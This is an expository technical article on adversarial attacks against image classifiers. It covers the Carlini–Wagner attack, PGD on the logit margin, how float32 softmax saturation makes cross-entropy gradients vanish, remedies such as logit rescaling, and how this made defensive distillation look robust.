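Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel, and the attacker can use any optimiser without clipping. Carlini and Wagner also tested two alternatives. Clipping the image after each step, as PGD does, can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the input without updating the stored momentum. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel is so far out of range that small changes to it don't affect the objective.

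With a good objective, the method of keeping pixel values in range made little difference. With f6 and random targets, the mean distance was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. These figures suggest that the objective did more than the change of variables to keep perturbations small. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, lists the logit objective first among several techniques behind the attack's small perturbations.

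For the comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search on c, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Each attack therefore took 200,000 gradient steps, compared with the 20 to 100 common in PGD. Most of these steps were unnecessary, because Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The finished L2 attack also restarts from random points around the image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Restarting reduced the distance by 12% on average in the first version's tests.

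The last step is to round each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. Rounding hardly affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, but it can undo a perturbation that is only slightly larger than the rounding error. When rounding broke an attack, a greedy search over nearby pixel values always restored it.

### Confidence and the other two norms

The finished attack replaces the zero in f with an adjustable limit:

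f(x′) = max( max over i≠t of z_i − z_t, −κ )

The loss now pushes the attack to continue until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ. At κ = 0 the attack stops on the decision boundary, where, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out, any slight further change may restore the original label. A larger κ makes the error more secure but requires a larger perturbation. In the toy classifier, the required L2 distance is (1 + κ/s)/√5, so raising κ from 0 to 1 doubles the distance at s = 1 but adds only 0.1% at s = 1,000. The same κ can therefore increase the required perturbation by very different amounts in models with different logit scales.

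Carlini and Wagner varied κ to study how well adversarial examples transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

The L2 attack can use gradient descent directly, but attacks under two other norms need extra steps. The L0 norm counts the pixels that the attacker changes, and this count has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner start by letting the L2 attack change every pixel. They then estimate how much each pixel's change contributes to the attack by multiplying the change by the gradient of f at that pixel. They freeze the pixel that contributes least and run the L2 attack again on the rest. They repeat these steps until the attack fails. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it produced L0 distances 1.5 times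 as large.

The L∞ norm counts only the largest change to the input, so gradient descent reduces that change while another grows past it, then reduces the other, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and lower it by 10% each time the attack keeps all changes below it.

### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy, a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy, and Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives mean distances for random target classes, and the success rate where an attack sometimes failed. JSMA is an earlier L0 attack that picks pixels greedily, and the table shows the better of its two variants for each dataset.

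| Norm and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L0, Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, JSMA | 45 | 58 | Never succeeded |
| L∞, Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, BIM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞, FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The table lists no competing L2 attack because DeepFool, the L2 method Carlini and Wagner compared theirs with, is untargeted. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats. When Carlini and Wagner chose the easiest wrong class for each image, their attack needed a mean distance of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. The first version of the paper also compares the attack with L-BFGS under random targets. L-BFGS needed a mean distance of 3.24 on MNIST, compared with 1.51 for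 the new attack. On CIFAR-10, L-BFGS needed 3.13, compared with 0.31, and failed on 17% of images.

The advantage was much smaller in the L∞ norm. BIM came close on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it beat Carlini and Wagner's attack when both targeted the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, with a mean distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092. The paper's claim that its attacks always find closer examples is therefore slightly too strong. Its claim that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet image any label is also slightly too strong. Changing that bit shifts a pixel value by 0.0039, which matches the untargeted mean of 0.004, but the mean was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the hardest of 100 sampled targets.

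### The loss without the attack

PGD on the margin keeps only the objective. The attacker chooses a norm and a budget ε, starts at a random point near the image and repeats

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − α · sign(∇_x m))

The projection Π enforces the budget, so there is no distance term and no c to search for. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) calls this attack PGDCW. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "PGD-cw" for attacks on a system that combines several models' predictions, where the attacker changes the predictions instead of an image. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) uses the "CW loss" in a one-step attack. According to *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), this loss is used because attacks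 on the cross-entropy fail against models with large logits.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, used PGD on the margin to check whether saturated softmaxes were making an ensemble look more robust than it was. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of four CIFAR-10 networks that had been adversarially trained together, so each network contained a softmax. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 52–53%. They then attacked the four networks' margins, averaging the resulting losses, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at 49.7%. A version of the ensemble that averages logits and contains no softmax scored 48.7%. The drop of about three points between the two attacks includes the effect of the extra steps, so saturation can't have inflated the measured accuracy by much.

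The full Carlini–Wagner attack returns a distance for each image, and its success rate counts errors at any distance. It can therefore succeed on 100% of MNIST images even when the model is considerably robust at a small budget. PGD on the margin loss shows only whether it causes an error on each image within one budget. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) makes the full attack's results comparable by reporting the number of successes at each ε.

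The count is fair only if both attacks use the same norm. In the toy classifier, the full L2 attack finds the perturbation (−0.2, 0.4), which counts as a failure under an L∞ budget of 0.35 because one coordinate changes by 0.4. PGD on the margin succeeds at the same budget with (−0.35, 0.35), where the margin is −0.05s. The ranking reverses under an L2 budget of 0.46, because the full attack needs an L2 norm of 0.447, while an L∞ attack that changes both inputs equally needs 0.471.

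At κ = 0, the full attack stops at the decision boundary, while PGD usually keeps lowering the margin until it has used its budget. Their adversarial examples can therefore differ in confidence and in how well they transfer, even when both attacks fool the same model on the same images.

### Where the two losses agree

With two classes, PGD takes the same steps on the margin as on the cross-entropy. Let y be the true class, j the other class, and u = z_j − z_y. The cross-entropy is

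CE = log(1 + exp(u))

Its derivative with respect to u is exp(u)/(1 + exp(u)), which is the softmax probability of class j, or 1 − p_y. By the chain rule,

∇_x CE = (1 − p_y) · ∇_x(z_j − z_y)

The factor 1 − p_y is positive for any finite logits, so the two gradients have the same sign in every pixel. A sign step on either loss therefore moves the input to the same point, where the signs match again. In exact arithmetic, FGSM, BIM and PGD each produce the same sequence of inputs with either loss if the starting point and step size are the same. The same is true of L2 attacks that divide the gradient by its length.

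Even with two classes, attacks that use the size of the gradient can behave differently under the cross-entropy than under the logit margin, because the factor 1 − p_y in the cross-entropy gradient changes during the attack. Adam, for example, averages past gradients, and the cross-entropy gives more weight to gradients from points where the model was less confident. The penalty method also differs, because the factor changes the balance between the objective and the distance.

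With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient can be written with the same factor in front:

∇_x CE = (1 − p_y) · Σ_{i≠y} q_i ∇_x(z_i − z_y), where q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)

The weights q_i add up to 1, so the cross-entropy direction is an average over all the rivals, while the margin uses only the strongest. This averaging makes the cross-entropy attack fail in Robey and colleagues' example, whereas a margin attack targets one of the two equally likely rivals and causes a misclassification with a single L2 step. But the strongest rival at the start isn't always the easiest class to reach, and the margin's direction can change abruptly when another rival becomes the strongest. The average changes more smoothly and takes account of rivals that are nearly as strong.

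The ratio of two weights is exp(z_i − z_k), so scaling up the logits puts more of the weight on the strongest rival. At the toy classifier's starting point, the weights of classes 2 and 3 are 0.731 and 0.269 when s = 1. At s = 10, the weight of class 3 is about 0.00005. The cross-entropy direction therefore gets closer to the margin direction as the model becomes more confident. The margin gradient is s(1, −2), so a sign step that lowers the margin is (−ε, +ε) for every s. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gives the same step at every s, however small the factor in front of its gradient becomes.

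### A direct comparison on ImageNet

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared the objectives of L-BFGS, iterative FGSM (BIM) and Carlini–Wagner separately from the rest of each attack. The researchers made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples per objective on an undefended ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. They also tested a plain "logit loss", which raises the target's logit and ignores the other classes.

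The experiment had two versions. The first multiplied every gradient by the same constant. The second rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. The figures are the mean numbers of iterations before the prediction changed to the target.

| Objective | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (L-BFGS) | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient (BIM) | 80 | 116 |
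| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Target logit and next most likely class (Carlini–Wagner) | 126 | 95 |

BIM is fastest with a shared multiplier because taking the sign of the gradient makes its steps much larger. It becomes the slowest when the steps are equal in total size, but that comparison puts it at a disadvantage. A sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, so its total size is large relative to its largest single change, which is what the L∞ norm measures. Consistent with this, Ozbulak and colleagues found much smaller L∞ perturbations with BIM.

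They conclude that the logit loss optimises slowly. When the loss uses the target logit alone, this is because raising the target's score does not lower the score of the leading class. Minimising the cross-entropy raises the first and lowers the second. They show that when the model confidently predicts some class r, the cross-entropy gradient towards a target t is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t.

The slow result for Carlini–Wagner is harder to explain, because that expression is also the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner objective when r is the leading class, so the two should start out in nearly the same direction. Ozbulak and colleagues implemented the objective as a combination of two logit gradients, with multipliers that they adjusted to produce a gap of κ = 20. This differs from following the gradient of the margin, which may account for the difference in speed. Their experiment is therefore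 weak evidence that the margin itself is slow. The loss also doesn't explain the full attack's reputation for slowness, since 250 iterations took 5.8 seconds with the Carlini–Wagner objective and 5.6 with the cross-entropy. The search over c and the restarts take far more time.

After the prediction changed, the logit objectives could keep raising the target's logit. With cross-entropy, the logit stopped rising because the gradient faded as the target's probability approached 1. In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by 1 − p_t, which starts close to 1 and shrinks only as the attack succeeds. In an untargeted attack, it is scaled by 1 − p_y, which is smallest at the start if the model is confident in the right answer.

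## How a saturated softmax destroys the cross-entropy gradient

In an untargeted attack, the factor 1 − p_y multiplies the whole cross-entropy gradient. Its size depends on how far the true class's logit is above all the other logits taken together. Call that lead M:

M = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

The softmax formula then gives

1 − p_y = exp(−M) / (1 + exp(−M))

which is within 5% of exp(−M) once M exceeds 3. When one rival is well ahead of the other wrong classes, M is almost equal to the logit margin m, so the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−m). Raising the margin by 10 divides the gradient by about 22,000. Tied rivals make M smaller than the margin. The difference is log 9, or 2.2, if all nine wrong classes in a ten-class model tie, and 6.9 if 999 of them do.

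As p_y approaches 1, the computed gradient degrades in three stages. It first shrinks but keeps a usable direction. Rounding then removes the true class's term and leaves the other classes' terms in place, so the gradient is nonzero but points the wrong way. Finally, underflow removes the remaining terms and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein describe this as a single step, in which the gradient is close to zero when p_y is close to 1 and finite arithmetic makes it exactly zero.

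### Where the terms disappear

A floating-point number stores a fixed number of significant bits and a separate power of two. Float32, a standard format for neural networks, has 24 significant bits. It can store 10⁻³⁰ accurately, but it rounds 1 + 10⁻³⁰ to 1.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the point at which this affects the softmax. With b significant bits, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b), and adding less than half that gap to 1 leaves it unchanged. So 1 + exp(−M) rounds to 1 when

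exp(−M) < 2^(−b), or M > b · log 2

For float32 the threshold is 16.6.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow all subtract the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. Without the subtraction, the exponential of any logit above about 88 would overflow in float32. When the classifier is right, the subtraction sets the true class's logit to 0, and the softmax denominator becomes 1 + exp(−M). If M is above the threshold, the denominator rounds to 1, so p_y is 1 and the loss is 0. The true class's entry in the gradient is p_y − 1, which is also 0. A rival's entry is its probability, exp(z_j − z_y), which remains accurate because the library never adds 1 to it.

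*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this Softmax Collapse and classifies it as an absorption error, in which a small number disappears when added to a much larger one. Barron and colleagues show that for logits 9, −9 and −9, the standard JAX functions return a loss of zero and a zero gradient for the true class. Maaz tested PyTorch with a tool that generates random inputs and checks whether the derivatives of each softmax output sum to zero, as they should. In float64, the tool found a failure at logits 0 and 37, just past the predicted threshold of 36.7.

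A rival's term vanishes only when exp(z_j − z_y) is too small for the floating-point format to represent. The smallest float32 number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, which corresponds to a gap of 87.3 between the two logits. Float32 can also store numbers down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹ with fewer significant bits, but some hardware and software settings replace them with zero to save time. If the computer keeps them, the rival's term lasts until a gap of about 104. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, give 103.28, where the exponential equals 2⁻¹⁴⁹, but rounding to the nearest number extends this to 103.97.

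The same calculations give the thresholds for other formats.

| Format | Significant bits | True-class term lost when M exceeds | Rival's term lost at a gap of (tiny numbers replaced by zero / kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 87 / 93 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 9.7 / 17.3 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 87 / 104 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 708 / 745 |

Yu and colleagues put 16-bit underflow at 16.64. The float32 threshold for losing the true-class term has the same value, 24 · log 2, but the two events are unrelated. The thresholds for the true-class term apply to M, so a ten-class float32 model with nine tied rivals reaches its threshold at a logit margin of 18.8, provided the computer sums the rivals' exponentials before adding the 1.

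Ordinary training can push margins this high because the cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* points out that large weights alone can inflate the margin. Barron and colleagues trained float32 networks on a small modular-arithmetic task with a corrected version of the loss. Margins levelled off near 18 with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and kept rising without it.

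### The toy classifier at three scales

Suppose the toy classifier runs in float32 and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.5. The starting point has margin s, and its distance to the decision boundary is the same for every s. The table compares a single sign step on each objective.

| s | Computed cross-entropy gradient in the logits | Cross-entropy step | Margin after it | Margin after a margin step |
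|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | (−0.5, +0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸) | (+0.5, +0.5) | 10 | −10 |
| 120 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 120 | −60 |

At s = 1 both steps change the label. At s = 20 the true class's term has vanished from the gradient, and almost all that remains is class 2's probability times the gradient of its logit, a positive multiple of (1, 1). The step raises z2 from 20 to 40, but it also raises z1 from 40 to 50 because z1 no longer affects the gradient. The margin falls only to 10. The attacker would need a budget of 1 to change the label in this direction, three times as much as in the best direction.

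At scale s = 120, class 2's probability should be 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for float32 and rounds to zero. Every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so FGSM returns the original input. The step computed from the logit margin is (−0.5, +0.5) at every scale and always succeeds.

Croce and Hein measured vanishing gradients by counting the zero entries. That count would reveal the problem at s = 120 but not at s = 20, where both entries of the input gradient are about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The loss is a better warning sign because it is exactly 0 in float32 in both cases.

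The direction at s = 20 also depends on something that should make no difference. Subtracting z1 from all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, and therefore the exact gradient too. The logits become

- 0
- −s(1 + x1 − 2x2)
- −s(2 + 2x1 − x2)

and class 2's remaining term is now a positive multiple of (−1, 2). FGSM moves to (−0.5, +0.5) and succeeds. So one of two models with identical probabilities on every input can look robust under FGSM while the other doesn't.

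Taking more steps helps at s = 20. With a step size of 0.1, BIM moves to (0.1, 0.1) and then (0.2, 0.2), which lowers the margin to 18 and then 16. Because 16 is below 16.6, the true-class term is nonzero again, the attack turns towards (−, +), and the label changes three steps later. This works only because the initial, wrong direction happens to lower the margin.

BIM never moves at s = 120 because the gradient at its starting point is zero. PGD's random start can avoid this problem. With small steps, about a fifth of the possible starting points lead to an error. The toy classifier is unusually favourable to random starts because it has only two inputs. On an image, the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so a random start usually changes the margin very little.

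The tests in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* suggest that the problem also affects networks with only ordinary training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that FGSM failed on had a computed loss below 10⁻⁸, which in float32 with the standard formula almost certainly means exactly zero. The paper then ran a second attack on the images that had resisted FGSM, targeting the second most likely class. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy changed as follows.

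| Network | FGSM: before, after | PGD: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 19.50%, 10.79% | 2.55%, 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10, same design with batch normalisation | 28.66%, 9.93% | 6.26%, 0.10% |
| TinyImageNet, wide residual network | 19.78%, 3.36% | 2.02%, 0.40% |

Some of FGSM's improvement comes from getting a second attempt that its baseline didn't have. The PGD comparison is fairer because the baseline got extra random starts to match. PGD gained much less, as the toy example would suggest, because later steps can recover from a bad first one. On the small CIFAR-10 network, training with weight decay cut the gain from 8.71 points to 4.48 for FGSM and from 0.87 to 0.19 for PGD. This fits the explanation that large weights cause the saturation.

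### Shrinkage without rounding

Shrinkage alone wouldn't have caused any of these failures, because it leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged. Saturation therefore harms FGSM, BIM and PGD under an L∞ budget only through numerical error. The logits still contain the information about which way to perturb the input, but the computer loses it when calculating the loss.

An L2 attack that divides the gradient by its length should also be unaffected by shrinkage, but calculating the length means squaring every entry. Barron and colleagues note, in the context of training, that squaring an entry smaller than 2⁻⁶³ (about 10⁻¹⁹) causes underflow in float32. If the other factors in the gradient are close to 1, this happens at a margin of about 44, long before the entries themselves vanish. Implementations that add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero can stall even earlier.

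Attacks that use the raw gradient slow down as the gradient shrinks. If each step adds 0.1 times the gradient, changing the toy classifier's label takes 6 steps at s = 1 and about 440 at s = 10. At s = 20 it would take about 2.4 million, even in exact arithmetic.

Adam is less sensitive to a shrinking gradient than raw gradient steps are. It divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the gradient's size plus a stabilising constant, usually 10⁻⁸. The steps therefore stay about the same length while the gradient is much larger than the constant, but shrink with the gradient once it is much smaller. Barron and colleagues place the changeover at a margin of about log(10⁸), or 18.4, in training.

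The same constant would affect an attacker who used Adam on the cross-entropy, possibly at a lower margin. If the gap between two logits changes at a rate of 0.01 with respect to a pixel, that pixel's gradient falls below 10⁻⁸ at a margin of 13.8, before float32 loses the true-class term. Carlini and Wagner's attack does use Adam, but its loss uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, so it avoids this shrinkage.

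### Restoring the gradient

The simplest remedy is to divide the logits by a constant T before computing the loss, which also divides the margin by T. Dividing the toy classifier's logits by s restores the s = 1 model, so FGSM succeeds at both s = 20 and s = 120. Scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) notes, so the attacker can test the resulting image on either version of the model. Croce and Hein found that rescaling alone made a previously ineffective PGD attack work against one CIFAR-10 defence.

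The division has to happen before the softmax. Multiplying the float32 loss by a million doesn't restore the true-class term, because the computer has already rounded p_y to 1.

T can also be too large. Yu and colleagues analyse how the main part of the gradient depends on the scale of the logits, and use the result to choose the scaling in a new attack loss. Dividing the logits by T multiplies this part by (1/T)(1 − p_y), where p_y is computed from the rescaled logits. This factor is tiny when T is too small, because 1 − p_y is close to zero, and also when T is too large, because 1/T is close to zero. By their formula, the best rescaled margin is about 1.28 with two classes and about 2.1 when the true class has nine rival classes with equal logits.

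The error bound assumes a fixed rounding error of 2⁻²³ in float32, whatever the size of the number. That is reasonable for p_y − 1, which is computed by subtracting numbers close to 1, but it overestimates the error in the other classes' terms, where rounding error shrinks with the term. The general advice to reduce the margin to around 1 or 2 is therefore more convincing than the exact optimum.

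Rescaling also changes each rival class's weight in the gradient. The weights become proportional to exp(z_i / T), so a larger T makes them more even. In the toy classifier at s = 20, class 2 has practically all the weight in exact arithmetic. Its share falls to 73% with T = 20 and to about 50.5% with T = 1,000. The gradient's signs happen to stay the same here, but on a model with a thousand classes, a large T gives weight to hundreds of classes that the attack has no realistic chance of reaching. A drop in accuracy after rescaling therefore doesn't prove that the softmax was saturated, since the new weights may have produced a better direction.

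Higher precision is a cleaner test because it leaves the exact weights unchanged, but it isn't always enough. In float64, the gradient at s = 20 has the right signs because the margin is below 36.7. At s = 120, float64 can store class 2's probability but still rounds the true-class term to zero. FGSM then moves to (+0.5, +0.5) instead of staying where it is, but still fails. The whole backward pass has to use float64, because if only the loss does, class 2's tiny term becomes zero again when the gradient reaches the float32 part of the network.

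Barron and colleagues change the formula instead of the precision. They compute the loss from the differences z_j − z_y as log(1 + exp(−M)), using a library function that calculates log(1 + a) accurately for tiny a. The true class's gradient is then minus the sum of the rivals' gradients, so it stays nonzero as long as theirs do. Maaz found that a PyTorch translation returned invalid gradients when two logits were about 10³⁰⁸ apart, and proposed a variant that avoids this. Both papers address numerical errors in general and don't test adversarial attacks, but the toy example shows what the corrected formula would do.

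| Remedy | Result at s = 20 | Result at s = 120 | Effect on rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the logits by s | Succeeds | Succeeds | More even |
| Float64 throughout | Succeeds | Moves the wrong way | None |
| Corrected formula, float32 | Succeeds | Doesn't move | None |
| Corrected formula, float64 | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
| Target the second most likely class | Succeeds | Succeeds | Other rivals no longer count towards success |

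*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* compared rescaling with changing the target, and found that targeting the second most likely class generally worked best in white-box attacks. At a budget of 8/255, this raised success rates on the small CIFAR-10 network by up to 11% for FGSM and 4.5% for PGD. It works well because, when the model is confident in the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy towards the second most likely class has almost the same direction as the gradient of the logit margin, and its terms are far from underflowing.

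### After a targeted attack succeeds

In a targeted attack using cross-entropy, the gradient factor 1 − p_t becomes tiny only after the model predicts the target class. Yu and colleagues derive the same factor for a successful targeted attack as for an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, although their experiments cover only untargeted attacks. The float32 thresholds therefore also apply here, with the target's lead in place of M.

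In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) observed this saturation on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with BIM and 1,000 with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40, using 100 steps. The model's average confidence in its prediction reached practically 100% within a few steps, while the highest logit kept rising. It rose less under BIM, which they attribute to BIM's use of the gradient's signs, which discards the relative sizes of its entries. Rounding may also have contributed, because once the target's logit leads by more than 16.6 in float32, the computed gradient has terms that lower the rivals' logits but none that directly raises the target's.

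This doesn't matter on the model under attack, because the image already has the desired label, but it could matter if the attacker plans to use the image on another model. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiments, transfer improved steadily as κ, the required lead, rose from 0 to 20. A raw-gradient attack on the cross-entropy slows greatly long before the lead reaches 20, since at a lead of 10 its gradient is down to about 1/22,000 of its initial scale. A sign-based attack keeps taking full-size steps until rounding removes the target's own term.

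Saturation should therefore make some targeted examples transfer less well. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a lead of 16.6 may be very large for one network and ordinary for another. Untargeted attacks on the cross-entropy don't have this problem, because 1 − p_y approaches 1 as the model becomes confident in a wrong label.

Pushing the lead higher also makes an adversarial example easier to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues propose flagging any image whose top logit is well above those of genuine training images in the same class. The top probabilities alone can't reveal this difference once they have all rounded to 1.

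## Defences that looked robust because the softmax was saturated

Defensive distillation is the best-known defence whose apparent robustness came from a saturated softmax. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Other researchers broke the defence within a year.

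### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image, such as an 80% chance that a digit is a 7 and a 20% chance that it is a 1. A second network learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network at T = 1. The softer labels were meant to make the second network overfit less.

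Changing the temperature saturates the softmax. During training the loss depends on z/T, so the network learns logits about T times larger than it otherwise would. Setting T back to 1 leaves these large logits in place. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the increase on MNIST with T = 100. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, an 83-fold increase.

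Papernot and colleagues noticed that distillation made the gradients attackers use smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, and presented this as the reason the defence worked. A gap of 69 between two logits is enough to produce that factor, because exp(−69) is about 10⁻³⁰.

Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that defensive distillation also worked against FGSM. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients alone can't explain this. Rounding can explain it, because a logit lead of 69 is far above 16.6, the lead at which float32 rounds the true class's term in the loss gradient to zero.

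### Repairing the attack that distillation had stopped

The original evaluation used JSMA, the greedy L0 attack. In each round, it selects the two pixels that will most increase the likelihood of the target class. It calculates α, the effect of changing the pair on the target's score, and β, the combined effect on all the other scores. It picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with positive α and negative β, and sets both pixels to fully on or fully off. The attack stops if it has changed 112 pixels without success. Against distillation at T = 100, it succeeded 0.45% of the time, and the average share of pixels it had to change rose from 2% to 14%.

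JSMA as published calculates α and β from the logits, so a saturated softmax shouldn't affect it. Carlini and Wagner argue that the logit version fails because it treats all logit changes as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the label. They say larger logits make this weakness worse.

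That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every α and β by 100 and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. A footnote in the same paper points to a simpler one. The defence's authors had told Carlini and Wagner that they used softmax outputs instead of logits when attacking distilled networks. The gradient of the target's probability is

∇p_t = p_t (∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j)

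and the factor p_t is about 10⁻³⁰ when the target's logit is 69 below the top one. An attack on log p_t, as in targeted cross-entropy, wouldn't have had this problem, because taking the logarithm cancels the factor.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and using the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also ranked pixels by α − β instead of −αβ, and changed one pixel at a time. Probabilities add up to 1, so β equals −α and both rules select the pixel that most increases the target's probability. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the logits by T.

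The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures tested, from 1 to 100. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The paper cautions that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since the attack had been tuned for distilled networks, but the results give no sign that distillation helped.

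Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the logit margin, published the following month, had a 100% success rate on both distilled and undistilled networks. The attacker doesn't need to know the temperature, because the search over c adapts to the scale of the logits. They also broke the defence by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples, a method that doesn't use the distilled network's gradients.

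Softmax saturation clearly made defensive distillation look robust. The logits had grown by roughly the predicted amount, and undoing that growth made a previously failed attack succeed almost every time. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method, connects it with gradient masking and proposes a modified version.

### A network that was partly robust

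Saturation can also make a partly robust network look more robust than it is. In 2019 Matan Atzmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that seemed to resist PGD almost completely. Croce and Hein divided its logits by factors of up to 1,000, and PGD began to work.

Yu and colleagues later ran several attacks on this network, each with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. They took the AutoAttack figure from RobustBench.

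| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD on the cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| GAMA-PGD, another variant of PGD | 79.69% |
| PGD on the DLR loss | 45.10% |
| PGD on the cross-entropy, with rescaled logits (MIFPE) | 40.15% |
| PGD on the logit margin | 40.07% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it.

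Ordinary PGD caused errors on only about 2% of the test images, and the margin attack on another 39%. Rescaling also changes the weights of the rival classes, but the rescaled attack ended within 0.1 points of the margin attack, which uses only the strongest rival. This suggests that escaping saturation mattered and the exact weighting hardly did. The network still classified about 40% of images correctly under the strongest attack, so this defence, unlike distillation, had a real effect.

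### Two cases that look similar

The Max-Mahalanobis defence produces a saturated softmax, but that isn't why it looked robust. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the softmax from training. They gave each class a fixed centre μ_i in the space of the network's features, the values in its last layer before classification. The training loss for an image with features f is

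½ ‖f − μ_y‖²

so every image moves towards the centre of its own class. In the main experiments each centre had length 10, and the centres were as far apart as possible.

If the logits are minus the squared distances to the class centres, an image whose features lie at its own class's centre has a true-class logit of 0. With ten classes, the other logits are all about −222. Halving the squared distances, as the training loss does, still leaves a gap of about 111. In float32, a rival class's softmax term rounds to zero once the gap exceeds 104, so the cross-entropy gradient for such an image would be exactly zero in both cases.

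Pang and colleagues used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence under test, in which PGD followed the training loss above instead of the cross-entropy. The untargeted attack pushed the features away from the true class's centre, and the targeted one pulled them towards another class's centre. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, untargeted PGD with 50 steps reduced accuracy to 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary network. Neither objective contains a softmax, so saturation can't have produced the 24.8%.

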